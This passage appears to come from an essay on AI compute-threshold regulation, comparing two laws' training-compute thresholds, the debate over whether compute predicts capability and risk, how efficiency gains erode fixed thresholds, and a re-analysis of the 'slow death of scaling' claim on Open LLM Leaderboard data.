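| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOPs | 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before deployment | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| Effect of exceeding it | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | The law treats the model as a frontier model |
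| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 |

The horizontal axis of Zhang and colleagues' frontier shows only pre-training FLOPs, but both laws count other compute as well. A model can therefore fall below 10²⁵ FLOPs on that axis and still exceed the EU's threshold. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible rules for deployed systems, finds no existing threshold regime that imposes a duty based on that compute.

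Regulators can apply compute thresholds before a training run starts, and developers of smaller models avoid the burden, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They add that compute alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must take. A description of the frontier is enough for a first filter, because the regulator needs to know that the most capable models mostly lie above the threshold, but not why.

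Sara Hooker (2024) doubts even the description in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so current compute thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the EU's threshold is fixed although the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and that regulators rely on developers' figures, which they cannot independently verify.

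Keeping a compute threshold up to date does require an explanation of why efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. If efficiency improves with time, by 2.8-fold a year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs matches what 10²⁶ FLOPs achieved about 2.2 years earlier. A regulator would then have to lower the threshold tenfold over that period to keep covering the same level of capability. If efficiency depended only on the scale of the run, the threshold could stay where it was.

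*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising the threshold over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. This would track the leading developers, whereas lowering the threshold would track a fixed level of capability. The European Commission can change the EU's figure through a delegated act, which does not need the full approval of Parliament.

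Lucas's critique applies to a threshold once duties depend on it. A developer may stop just below the threshold or shift computation to places where the law does not count it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries as possible ways around the rules. The threshold could therefore weaken the correlation between counted compute and capability that justified it.

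A legal cap on compute would depend on the explanation even more than a filter does. In the example above, after three years without compute growth, effective compute would be 22 times as high in one case and unchanged in the other.

### The "slow death of scaling"

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Hooker argues that a model's size now predicts its abilities less well than it used to, and that large models often do not outperform smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated the essay's main comparison on both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each date, they took the best score any model with up to 13 billion parameters had reached and checked which larger models scored below it.

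On the first version, which Hooker had used, the best small models had caught up with the large ones on many of the tests. On the second version, small models outscored large ones much more often on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro or GPQA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the case for a slow death of scaling depends on which benchmarks are used.

Their comparison supports that conclusion but does not measure how much compute matters. The best score so far among small models can only rise, and it rises faster when more people train small models, so a large model can fall below it even if large models are better on average. The comparison also ranks models by parameter count, not training FLOPs. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 70B used about the same training compute, so a higher score for the smaller model would not be evidence against the importance of compute.

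The dependence on benchmarks also complicates regulation. A compute threshold is a single number, but models may become capable enough to worry about at different amounts of compute in different areas, such as broad knowledge and mathematics.
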